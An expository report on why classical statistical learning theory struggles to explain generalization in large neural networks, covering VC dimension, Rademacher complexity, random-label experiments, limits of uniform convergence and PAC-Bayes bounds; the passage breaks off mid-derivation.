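# Statistical learning theory and the behaviour of large trained neural networks

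## What a theory of trained networks has to explain

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when, and how far, a model's performance on a finite sample carries over to new data. It gives useful answers for small and simple models. For large neural networks, such as those behind current image recognition and chatbots, its classical guarantees give almost no information, even though these networks predict well on new data.

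Other mathematics has had more success with networks. There are exact results about single layers and single steps of training, and formulas that describe how the performance of whole families of networks changes as they grow. Researchers mostly lack a theory that would explain why an individual trained network computes the function it does and predict how it will behave.

### A function with adjustable numbers

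A neural network is a function. Numbers go in, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and numbers come out, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". The building block is the neuron, which Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define as

$$\nu(x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b).$$

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant $b$ (the bias), and passes the result through a fixed function $\sigma$, the activation function. One common activation function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a row of neurons that all take the same inputs. In a feedforward network, the simplest common kind, each layer takes the outputs of the layer before it as its inputs. Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. The activation function matters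 because without it every layer would be a linear map, and a stack of linear maps is another linear map.

The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. Roberts and Yaida, in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, set the layered structure aside at first and write the network as $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the list of parameters. Each choice of $\theta$ gives a different function. A learning method's hypothesis class is the set of all functions it could return, and training picks one of them. Modern systems have hundreds of billions of parameters, according to Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

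Training starts from random values of $\theta$. It needs examples, each a pair of an input $x_i$ and the right answer $y_i$, and it needs a loss $\ell$, a number that measures how wrong an output is. The training loss is the average over the $n$ examples:

$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

Gradient descent is the standard way to lower it. The gradient $\nabla \hat{R}$ is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the training loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Every step moves all the parameters against their slopes at once:

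$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \hat{R}(\theta_t).$$

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate, and a simple example shows its effect. Suppose the model is $f(x;\theta)=\theta x$ with a single parameter, the only training example is $x=1$, $y=3$, and the loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$, whose slope is $\theta-3$. Starting from $\theta=0$ with a learning rate of 0.1, $\theta$ moves to 0.3, then to 0.57, and gradually approaches 3. With a learning rate of 1, it reaches 3 in one step. With a learning rate of 2, it alternates between 6 and 0 forever, and with any larger rate the swings grow without limit. Real training applies the same kind of rule to billions of parameters, usually with a gradient computed from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole set (stochastic gradient descent).

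### Training loss and test loss

The goal of training is a low loss on inputs that were not used in training. A low training loss does not guarantee this, since a program that stored every example and answered at random on everything else would have a training loss of zero but be useless on new inputs. To define the loss on new inputs precisely, the theory assumes that training examples and later ones are all drawn independently from the same probability distribution over pairs $(x,y)$. The quantity of interest is then the expected loss on a fresh draw, $R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(x;\theta),y)]$.

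Nobody knows this distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats the assumption as an idealization that separates the sample from the population, and does not claim that real data come from a simple mechanism. The assumption can fail in ordinary ways. If a hospital buys a different scanner, or people start writing about something that happened after the training text was collected, the new inputs no longer come from the old distribution. A guarantee that rests on the assumption then no longer applies, even if its proof is correct.

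As long as the assumption holds, $R$ is easy to measure. The developer holds some examples back from training and averages the loss on them to get the test loss. These examples had no influence on the network, so it can be treated as a fixed function and the ordinary statistics of polling apply. The error rate on $m$ test examples estimates the true error rate with a standard error of at most $1/(2\sqrt{m})$, which is half a percentage point for 10,000 examples. This reasoning fails for the training examples, because training adjusts $\theta$ to do well on them. The difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data is the generalization gap, and much of statistical learning theory consists of attempts to bound this gap from the training data alone.

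People want such a bound, even though a test set is easy to use, because a test set can only measure a network after it has been built. The measurement doesn't explain why the error is low or predict the error of a network that doesn't exist yet.

### Representation, optimization, generalization

Zhao points out that a trained network is useful only if some setting of its parameters gives a good function, training finds good parameters, and the resulting function continues to do well on new data. Cohen and Razin (2024) call these three problems expressiveness, optimization and generalization in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) assigns them to approximation theory, non-convex optimization, and probability and statistics, respectively.

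A short identity shows how they fit together. Write $\mathcal{F}$ for the hypothesis class, $\hat f$ for the function that training returns, and $f^\star$ for the best predictor of any kind. Then

$$R(\hat f) - R(f^\star) = \Big[\inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}} R(f) - R(f^\star)\Big] + \Big[R(\hat f) - \inf_{f\in\mathcal{F}} R(f)\Big].$$

The first bracket is the loss that the architecture would leave even with the best possible parameters. The second is the extra loss from not having those parameters, either because gradient descent left the training loss higher than necessary or because a low training loss failed to carry over to new data. Splitting the second bracket into these two parts gives three error terms in total, and Petersen and Zech organize their whole textbook around them.

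Of the three, representation has the cleanest theorems. Work by George Cybenko, Kurt Hornik and others around 1990 proved universal approximation, which means that a network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired. For one input, a simple construction uses neurons that switch from 0 to 1 at chosen points along the line, each weighted by the amount the target function has changed since the previous point. Their sum is a staircase that follows the target. If the target's slope never exceeds $\rho$, about $\rho/\varepsilon$ steps on an interval of length 1 keep the staircase within $\varepsilon$ of the target everywhere.

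With more inputs the staircase becomes a grid, and the number of cells grows exponentially. Ten divisions along each axis make 100 cells for two inputs and $10^{784}$ for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. So, as Zhao stresses, the theorem alone doesn't determine how large a network has to be or how to find its parameters. Andrew Barron proved in 1993 that, for a restricted class of functions defined by their frequency content, $k$ hidden neurons can reduce the squared error to the order of $1/k$ without a grid. Whether the functions behind photographs and prose belong to some class that can be approximated with so few neurons is a question about the data as much as about networks.

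In practice, gradient descent from a random start usually gets the training loss very low, although the loss is not convex and so looks hard to optimize. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so any flat spot is the bottom. Cohen and Razin use linear networks, which have no activation function, to show how easily this property is lost. If the parameter $\theta$ in the toy model above is replaced by a product $\theta_1\theta_2$, the model can still compute exactly the multiples of $x$, but the loss becomes $\tfrac12(\theta_1\theta_2-3)^2$. At $\theta_1=\theta_2=0$ both slopes are zero, so gradient descent started there never moves, although the loss is 4.5 and could be 0. Larger networks have many flat spots of this kind.

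A theory also has to explain generalization. Large networks are often overparameterized, meaning that they have more parameters than training examples, so many settings of $\theta$ can fit the training data equally well. Some of these settings would perform terribly on new data. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective on the forum LessWrong, describes the field's aim in 2016 as extending statistical learning theory to deep networks and deriving bounds on how well they generalize. This effort started from a classical kind of guarantee that covers every function in the hypothesis class at once.

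The three problems are hard to solve separately. When many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, the one that gradient descent reaches depends on its starting point and path, so explaining generalization may first require explaining optimization. Zhao therefore treats the three problems as interlocking constraints.

### Complexity, not secrecy

Anyone with a neural network's files can inspect everything inside it, even though such networks are often called black boxes. Simon and colleagues note that a researcher can record every weight, neuron output, gradient and loss value at every training step. The researcher also knows the exact rule that produced each step from the one before. Few sciences have such complete access to what they study. Roberts and Yaida compare the situation with the theory of steam, where the existence of molecules was once disputed, whereas a network's neurons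 are known to exist because people built them.

On both accounts, the obstacle is complexity. The final parameters depend on the random start, the learning algorithm and the training examples, through a long series of nonlinear steps in which each parameter's change depends on the other parameters. The data are also complex. Anyone can look at the training examples, but no one has a compact description of the distribution that photographs or sentences come from. A researcher can therefore follow the arithmetic from an input to the output without having a much shorter explanation of that output.

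### Three scales

It helps to sort theoretical results by the size of what they describe. The micro-scale covers part of a network (a weight, a neuron or a layer) or a short stretch of its training. The macro-scale covers what function one whole trained network has learned, how well it does on new data and how it behaves. The supra-scale covers averages over many networks, limits of infinite size, and trends across networks of different sizes.

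| Scale | A question with a theoretical answer | A question without one |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | How large should the random starting weights be, so that signals neither die out nor blow up on their way through the layers? | Which features of the data will a given layer come to respond to? |
| Macro | How far is this network's measured test error likely to be from its true error rate on the same distribution? | What procedure has this network learned, and what will it do on an unusual input? |
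| Supra | How should the learning rate change as a network gets wider? | What sets the exponent in a scaling law, the formula that relates loss to size, data and compute? |

The macro-scale answer in the table is the polling calculation from above, which would hold for any fixed function and so doesn't depend on an understanding of networks. The answers in the other two rows do come from theory about networks, and even a sceptic gives them some weight. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, followed an unenthusiastic review of the paper by Simon and colleagues by the same writer. After rereading the literature, the writer credited work on signal propagation, and the rules for transferring settings between widths that grew out of it, with cumulative progress and predictions that held up in practice. The same post says that a theory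 explaining why overparameterized networks generalize, why particular architectural choices work and which features get learned is far from established.

These labels are only a way of sorting, and authors draw the lines differently. Simon and colleagues call training loss and test loss "macroscopic" because each is an aggregate over many examples, and they use the same word for the laws that relate loss to model size. This report places the test loss of one network at the macro-scale and the trend across sizes at the supra-scale. For Roberts and Yaida, the microscopic description is how a network computes its output, and the macroscopic question is why it computes one function and not another. Their macroscopic question is close to the macro-scale here, although they approach it by calculating a probability distribution over trained networks, which is a supra-scale object.

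### An average can be simple when the function is not

A number averaged over many inputs can follow a simple law even when the function being averaged has no simple description. Suppose someone flips a fair coin for each of a million inputs and records the results in a table, which defines a function. The share of heads will be 50%, give or take about 0.05 percentage points. But a counting argument shows that, in any fixed language of description, fewer than one in a thousand such tables has a description more than ten bits shorter than the full million-bit list. Although trained networks are very different from coin flips because they learn a great deal of real structure, the example shows that a simple law for the average is not evidence that the function is simple.

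Loss is an average of this sort. Two networks with the same error rate of 1% may fail on entirely different inputs. Zhao makes the related point that a function can approximate its target well on average over the data and still behave badly where data are rare, because errors there barely affect the average.

Averages can also hide how a network improves. In a simple model from Zhao, a network acquires separate skills one at a time, the most frequently needed first, and the loss is the total frequency of the skills it still lacks. Let the frequency of the $i$-th skill be proportional to $1/i^2$. After ten skills the remaining loss is about 5.8% of its starting value, after a hundred it is about 0.6%, and after a thousand about 0.06%. This is very nearly a power law, as in real scaling laws, even though the network acquires each skill in a single jump. (Not every reported jump in ability is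 real, because applying a pass mark to a smoothly rising score also produces one.) The loss curve would be the same whatever the skills were, so nobody could infer from it what the network can do.

A team choosing the size of its next model can learn much of what it needs from averages, but someone auditing a particular model can't. *Quick Paper Review*, the LessWrong review of Simon and colleagues, makes this a main complaint, arguing that a theory of aggregate statistics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm that any particular network has learned. A commenter on the review compared networks with materials. Almost anything will behave like a gas under the right conditions, whatever its molecules are, but the point at which a piece of metal fractures can depend on the details of that piece. The commenter expected the properties of trained networks to lie along a spectrum between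 these two cases.

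## Guarantees that cover every function a network could compute

The classical way to bound the generalization gap from the training data alone is to prove that training error is close to true error for every function in the hypothesis class at once. This property is called uniform convergence. If it holds, the two errors are close for whichever function training produces.

### Counting functions

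The simplest case is a class $\mathcal{H}$ with finitely many functions, where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Take a single function $h$, fixed before anyone draws the data. On each of the $n$ examples it errs with probability $R(h)$, so its training error $\hat R(h)$ is an average of $n$ independent coin flips. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray:

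$$\Pr\big[\,|R(h)-\hat R(h)| \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 50,000 examples, the chance of being off by one percentage point or more is below one in 10,000.

Training doesn't fix $h$ in advance, so the argument has to cover every function that training might have picked. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The chance that any function in the class is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is therefore at most $2|\mathcal{H}|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a small number $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

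$$|R(h)-\hat R(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{for every } h\in\mathcal{H}.$$

The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, which is proportional to the number of bits needed to identify one function in the class. Zhao interprets the bound as a form of Occam's razor, because when a function with a short description fits many examples, the fit is unlikely to be luck.

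Suppose that $n$ is 50,000, $\delta$ is 0.05 and each parameter is a 32-bit number. A model with ten parameters has at most $2^{320}$ settings, so $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ is about 222 and the bound is about 0.05. This guarantee is useful, since a training error of 3% would mean a true error of at most about 8%. With a million parameters, $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ is about 22 million and the bound is about 15. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 15 is vacuous, meaning that it rules nothing out. The bound passes 1 at around 4,500 parameters. Reducing the bound for a million parameters to 0.05 would take more than four billion examples.

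### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

The union bound is loose because it adds up the failure probabilities as if no two functions ever failed together. Two networks that differ only in the last digit of one weight make practically the same mistakes, yet the bound counts them separately. It also gives no guarantee for an infinite class. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis dealt with both problems by counting the different ways the functions can label a finite sample, instead of counting the functions themselves.

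A class of functions shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points 0 or 1, some function in the class produces that labelling. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter the three corners of a triangle but no set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the number of achievable labellings on larger sets grows only polynomially with the number of points. On 100 points, lines can produce at most 166,751 of the roughly $10^{30}$ possible labellings.

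The proof of the resulting bound compares the training set with an imaginary second sample of the same size. Functions that agree on all $2n$ points are interchangeable, so the union bound has to run only over labellings of those points. For a class of VC dimension $k$, the gap is then at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln(n/k)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For yes-or-no classification, a class of functions is learnable from finitely many examples, whatever the data distribution, exactly when its VC dimension is finite. This is also the condition for a guarantee that covers every function in the class.

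VC dimension need not track the number of parameters. Zhao's example is the family $\operatorname{sgn}(\sin(ax))$, which has the single parameter $a$ and infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can match any labelling of suitably placed points. For ReLU networks the two are closely linked. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension $d(W,L)$ attainable with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers satisfies

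$$c\,WL\log(W/L)\;\le\; d(W,L)\;\le\; C\,WL\log W$$

for some constants $c$ and $C$. Their lower bound comes from an explicit network that stores the desired labels in the binary digits of its weights and uses its later layers to read the digits out, several at a time. Depth therefore adds capacity even when the number of parameters stays the same, and a deep network can shatter many more points than it has parameters. A bound of this kind needs more examples than parameters before it gives any information, and overparameterized networks have fewer.

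VC dimension refers to the worst possible set of points. Rademacher complexity asks how flexible the class is on the inputs at hand. For functions with outputs $\pm1$ it is

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(\mathcal{H})=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(x_i)\Big],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ by the toss of a fair coin. In words: give the inputs random labels, find the function in the class that agrees with them best, and average its score over many rounds of tossing. A class with one function scores 0, and a class that can fit every labelling scores 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between true and training error is at most the average of this score over training sets plus $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$, which is only 0.006 for 50,000 examples. So a network could have an enormous VC dimension and still come with a good guarantee, provided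 that it fits random labels badly on ordinary photographs.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers twice with the same settings, once on the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random one. They used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in a thousand classes. The CIFAR10 networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters.

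They also trained networks with and without regularization, which here means any technique meant to keep training from fitting noise. Examples are weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (setting random neuron outputs to zero during training) and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped or altered copies of the images). All figures below are percentages, and the random-label runs used no regularization.

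| Network and data | Test accuracy, true labels, regularized | Test accuracy, true labels, unregularized | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 89.05 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 81.22 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers, CIFAR10 | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Plain network, one hidden layer, CIFAR10 | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
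| Inception V3, ImageNet | 77.84 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly and necessarily did no better than guessing on test images. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. Networks also fitted images of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the share randomized, so the networks still learned from the remaining true labels while memorizing the random ones.

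Regularization helped, but it doesn't account for the results. On CIFAR10 the unregularized networks lost at most about five points. The loss on ImageNet was larger, 18 points, and data augmentation alone won back 13 of them, yet 59.80% is still very far from the 0.1% that guessing would give. Nor did regularization reliably stop memorization. With dropout and weight decay on, Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. (AlexNet on CIFAR10 was an exception: with weight decay it failed to fit them.)

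A short construction in the same paper makes the memorization less surprising. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can produce any outputs on $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions. The construction projects the points onto a line so that no two coincide, then places one neuron's kink just before each point. Each successive neuron along the line can then adjust the output at the next point without changing the outputs at earlier ones. For CIFAR10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest of these networks.

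Later work has used the test to measure capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained GPT-style language models on random data and found that they could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, so about 46,000 parameters could store them at that rate. Even if each of a million parameters counted for 3.6 bits instead of 32, the counting bound would fall only from 15 to 5, which is still far too large to be useful.

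Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave a network an extra output trained to predict a random label for each training image, and used that output's accuracy to estimate Rademacher complexity. They then reduced memorization by penalizing that accuracy during training. This improved generalization in some cases and harmed it in others, depending on the dataset and training set-up, which is evidence against equating memorization with overfitting. Memorization also may not mean storing each example separately. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports positive interactions between memorized examples, including when the inputs are random pixels.

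### Which explanations the experiment rules out

The two unregularized Inception runs on CIFAR10 use the same architecture, images, optimizer, optimizer settings and number of examples. The gap between training and test accuracy is about 14 points in one run and 90 in the other. A bound on this gap that depends only on what the runs share has to hold for both, so it can't be lower than about 90 points.

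This rules out three explanations that Zhang and colleagues name. The architecture's VC dimension and its Rademacher complexity on the images are the same in both runs. The definition of Rademacher complexity doesn't involve the true labels, and its value must be close to 1 if the network can fit any labelling. Uniform stability limits how much replacing one training example can change the loss on any input. It is a worst case over all training sets, including randomly labelled ones, so it is also the same in both runs.

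Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why we can't, without further argument, dismiss the architecture's full class as irrelevant by saying that stochastic gradient descent only reaches a small, simple part of it. If the reachable part were simple, training error would have to stay close to true error. True error on random labels is high, so training error would have been high too. But gradient descent reached functions that fit the random labels, so the reachable part isn't simple.

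The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also argues that, because training error goes to zero even when the labels contain no pattern to learn, a proof that gradient descent converges may not help explain why the trained network generalizes.

The experiment leaves other explanations open. The two runs can still differ in quantities computed from the trained weights or from how confidently the network classifies its training examples. The set of functions that gradient descent reaches on true labels can also differ from the set it reaches on arbitrary labels. Nor does the experiment contradict any theorem. As Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, a guarantee that holds under every data distribution requires a class of low capacity, but an algorithm can do well on a particular distribution without such a class. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset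 Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, attribute the missing part of the explanation to the data distribution. The classical bounds allow for data with no helpful structure, whereas in photographs brightness varies smoothly within objects and jumps at their edges, and they argue that networks exploit this kind of structure.

### Restricting the class to what gradient descent returns

After 2016 many researchers tried an approach that the experiment had not ruled out. They looked for a property that gradient descent gives to networks trained on real data, such as weights that stay close to their random starting values, and applied uniform convergence only to networks with that property.

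Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first checked how such bounds change with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one example at a time, until the networks classified 99% of the training examples by a wide margin. Test error fell with the number of examples roughly as $n^{-0.43}$. The distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and two prominent bounds built on such quantities grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Doubling the data thus cut the test error by about a quarter but raised the bounds by 60% or more, so the bounds do not explain why more data helped. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

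They then asked whether any choice of restricted class could work, however clever. Choose a collection $\mathcal{S}$ of typical training sets with total probability at least $1-\delta$, and let $\mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{S}}$ contain only the functions that the algorithm returns on them. The tightest possible bound of this type is

$$\sup_{S\in\mathcal{S}}\;\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{S}}}\big|R(h)-\hat R_S(h)\big|,$$

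with $\mathcal{S}$ chosen to make it as small as possible. Nobody can shrink the class further without leaving out functions that the algorithm actually returns.

Their main counterexample is a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part $x_1=2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$, and a noise part $x_2$ made of $D$ independent Gaussian numbers with variance $32/D$. The squared length of the noise part is therefore about 32. One gradient step from zero, with a learning rate of 1, gives the weights

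$$w_1=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_{2,i}.$$

The classifier is right whenever its output times the label is positive. On a new input, the signal part contributes exactly 4 to this product, and the noise part contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about $32\sqrt{n/D}$. If $D$ is a thousand times $n$, this standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier gets fewer than one new input in 10,000 wrong. On a training example, the noise part adds about 32 because $w_2$ contains a copy of that noise, so the total is near 36. Reversing the sign of the noise part in every training example changes the product to about $4-32=-28$, and the classifier gets all of them wrong.

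The reversed training set is as probable as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric. Any collection of training sets with total probability at least 3/4 must therefore contain both some set $S$ and its reversal $S'$. The function learned from $S$ has a true error near 0 but an error of 100% on $S'$, so the bound is near 1.

This is why restricting the class doesn't help. Even if every function in it has a tiny true error, uniform convergence requires each one to do well on every training set in the collection, including the set that is bad for that function. Each function has its own bad set, but the $\delta$ allowance discards a single batch of training sets for all functions together, so it doesn't remove these pairings.

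Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network trained in the ordinary way. The inputs lay on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons had to tell which sphere a point was on. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label. The new set has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it. The learned boundary ran between the spheres nearly everywhere, but close to each training point it bulged far enough to enclose the neighbouring point on the other sphere.

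They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities around the training data. The two examples make this plausible but don't establish it for networks trained on photographs or text. They also say that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularization, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats this caveat.

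### Replies to Nagarajan and Kolter

Nagarajan and Kolter had noticed that deleting the noise weights $w_2$ from their linear classifier leaves a simpler classifier with a good guarantee. They thought that this would not fully explain why the original one works. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, made a general method out of this kind of substitution. For a learned function $\hat h$ and any stand-in $Q$,

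$$R(\hat h)-\hat R(\hat h)=\big[R(\hat h)-R(Q)\big]+\big[R(Q)-\hat R(Q)\big]+\big[\hat R(Q)-\hat R(\hat h)\big].$$

If $Q$ comes from a simpler class, uniform convergence can bound the middle bracket. The outer brackets measure how much $Q$ differs from the network it replaces, on new data and on the training data, and need separate arguments.

One of the examples from Negrea and colleagues is a simplified version of the spheres. The inputs are strings of bits, and the label depends on whether most of the bits are ones. The learned classifier is right everywhere except on the exact opposites of its training strings (every bit flipped). Its true error is negligible, but uniform convergence fails as before because the opposites form an equally probable training set. To build the stand-in, they discard the first $k$ bits of each training string and redraw them at random each time the classifier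 is used. This barely changes the true error, but it spreads out the mistakes so that the stand-in seldom errs on any given opposite. With 50,000 training strings of 100 bits, discarding 30 bits gives a bound of about 0.0006.

Their other example is overparameterized linear regression with noisy labels, where the stand-in is the same procedure run on noise-free labels. They first claimed the result under weaker assumptions than earlier work on the problem had used, but restated it under the earlier assumptions after Alexander Tsigler pointed out an error. The difference between the stand-in and the original doesn't shrink to zero as the data grow, so uniform convergence provides only part of the explanation. In both examples the data distribution is fully known, so it is possible to design a good stand-in. Someone with a network trained on photographs would have to find one without that knowledge.

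Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) questioned the absolute value in the definition in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*. In the bad pairings, the function has a low true error but a high error on the training set it is paired with. A guarantee only has to exclude the reverse, a low training error with a high true error, and Zhou and colleagues show that the construction does not rule out such one-sided bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this restriction, but argue that existing proof techniques control both sides at once and that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

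Zhou and colleagues also obtained a positive result for linear regression with a few useful features and a very large number of nearly useless ones. In this setting, the smallest weights that fit the noisy training data exactly are known to predict as well as possible in the limit. The worst gap between training error and true error grows without limit over all weight vectors of that size, but the worst true error among those with zero training error converges to the best achievable value. Small weights and a perfect fit are enough together, though neither is enough alone. Requiring a perfect fit also excludes the bad pairings, in which the training error is high. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extended the approach to finite samples and to more general classes of linear predictors with Gaussian data.

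So uniform convergence still works in modified forms, at least for problems simple enough to analyse by hand. Nagarajan and Kolter's result still rules out its most direct use, a two-sided bound on a class that contains the learned function. Their result doesn't conflict with the classical theorem that learnability requires uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the theorem is about learning under every distribution, whereas the puzzle about networks concerns one algorithm on one distribution.

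### Bounds that use only the training set and the result

Other negative results don't depend on uniform convergence as a proof technique. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) showed that common types of bound must sometimes be very loose for the smallest-weight solution in linear regression. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) found more settings where a classifier generalizes even though bounds based on its margin are weak.

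In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved a much broader result. If a class has VC dimension $d$ and the training set has at most $d/2$ examples, no formula that uses only the training set, the learned function and the class can estimate the true error to within about $1/8$ for all algorithms and distributions. Any such formula fails for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution that the theorem considers.

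A small example shows where a number like $1/8$ can come from. Suppose the data are spread evenly over $d$ points that the class shatters. At least half the points are missing from the training set, and their labels could be anything. A function that fits the training set might be right on all the missing points, giving a true error of 0, or wrong on half of them, giving about $1/4$. The formula has the same inputs in both cases, so the best estimate it can give is $1/8$, which is off by $1/8$ either way.

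Letting the formula also depend on the training algorithm helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues show that if an algorithm learns certain rich families of functions well, no estimate of its error can be accurate under every distribution. They conclude that a bound can be tight for overparameterized networks only under suitable assumptions about the algorithm or the data, and they recommend working on specific combinations of the two. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds their theorem covers.

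## Guarantees for the particular network that training found

When a bound has to cover every function in a class on equal terms, the worst function determines how loose it is. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, treat networks unequally. Before looking at the data, the analyst spreads probability over all possible networks. A trained network gets a tight guarantee if it lies where there is plenty of probability, and a loose one otherwise. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".)

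### The PAC-Bayes bound

Let $P$ be the distribution that the analyst fixes in advance, and let $Q$ be a second distribution over networks, chosen after training. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training examples, every $Q$ satisfies

$$R(Q)\;\le\;\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

The prior $P$ must not depend on the training data, but it doesn't have to be realistic, because a bad prior loosens the bound without making it false. The posterior $Q$ can depend on the data in any way and, despite its name, doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule. $R(Q)$ and $\hat R(Q)$ are the true error and training error of a randomized classifier that draws fresh parameters from $Q$ for every input.

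The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is the average of $\ln(q(\theta)/p(\theta))$ over parameters $\theta$ drawn from $Q$, where $q$ and $p$ are the two densities. It is zero when $Q$ equals $P$ and grows as $Q$ concentrates where $P$ has little probability. It appears where the counting bound had $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$.

Normal distributions make this concrete. Suppose $P$ gives a weight the variance $\lambda$ around its random starting value $w_0$, and $Q$ gives it the variance $s$ around a trained value $w$. That weight then adds

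$$\tfrac12\Big[\tfrac{s}{\lambda}-1+\tfrac{(w-w_0)^2}{\lambda}+\ln\tfrac{\lambda}{s}\Big]$$

to the divergence. A weight that has barely moved and can vary as freely as the prior allows adds almost nothing. If the network only works when the weight's standard deviation is a hundred times smaller than the prior's, the weight adds at least 4.1. A network therefore gets a good bound when most of its weights tolerate a lot of noise.

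Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to obtain the first useful bounds for overparameterized networks. The task was to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with 55,000 training images and networks of 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters. They trained each network as usual, then used gradient descent to minimize the bound by adjusting the mean and variance of every weight.

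For a network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144, or about 0.01 per parameter. The randomized network's training error was 2.8%, so the formula above gives a bound of about 24%. A sharper version of the theorem, which improves the bound most when errors are rare, gave 16.1%. Across six architectures, the bounds ranged from 16% to 22% and applied only to the randomized networks. Those networks had test errors of about 3.5%, while the original networks had test errors of less than 2%.

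When Dziugaite and Roy trained on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound became vacuous. A PAC-Bayes bound can therefore differ between two training runs of the same architecture, unlike any bound based on uniform convergence over the full class.

### Description length instead of class size

A simpler version needs no randomness. Fix a code that describes networks as strings of bits, in which no complete description is the beginning of another, and let $L(h)$ be the length of the description of $h$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network $h$ that has a description satisfies

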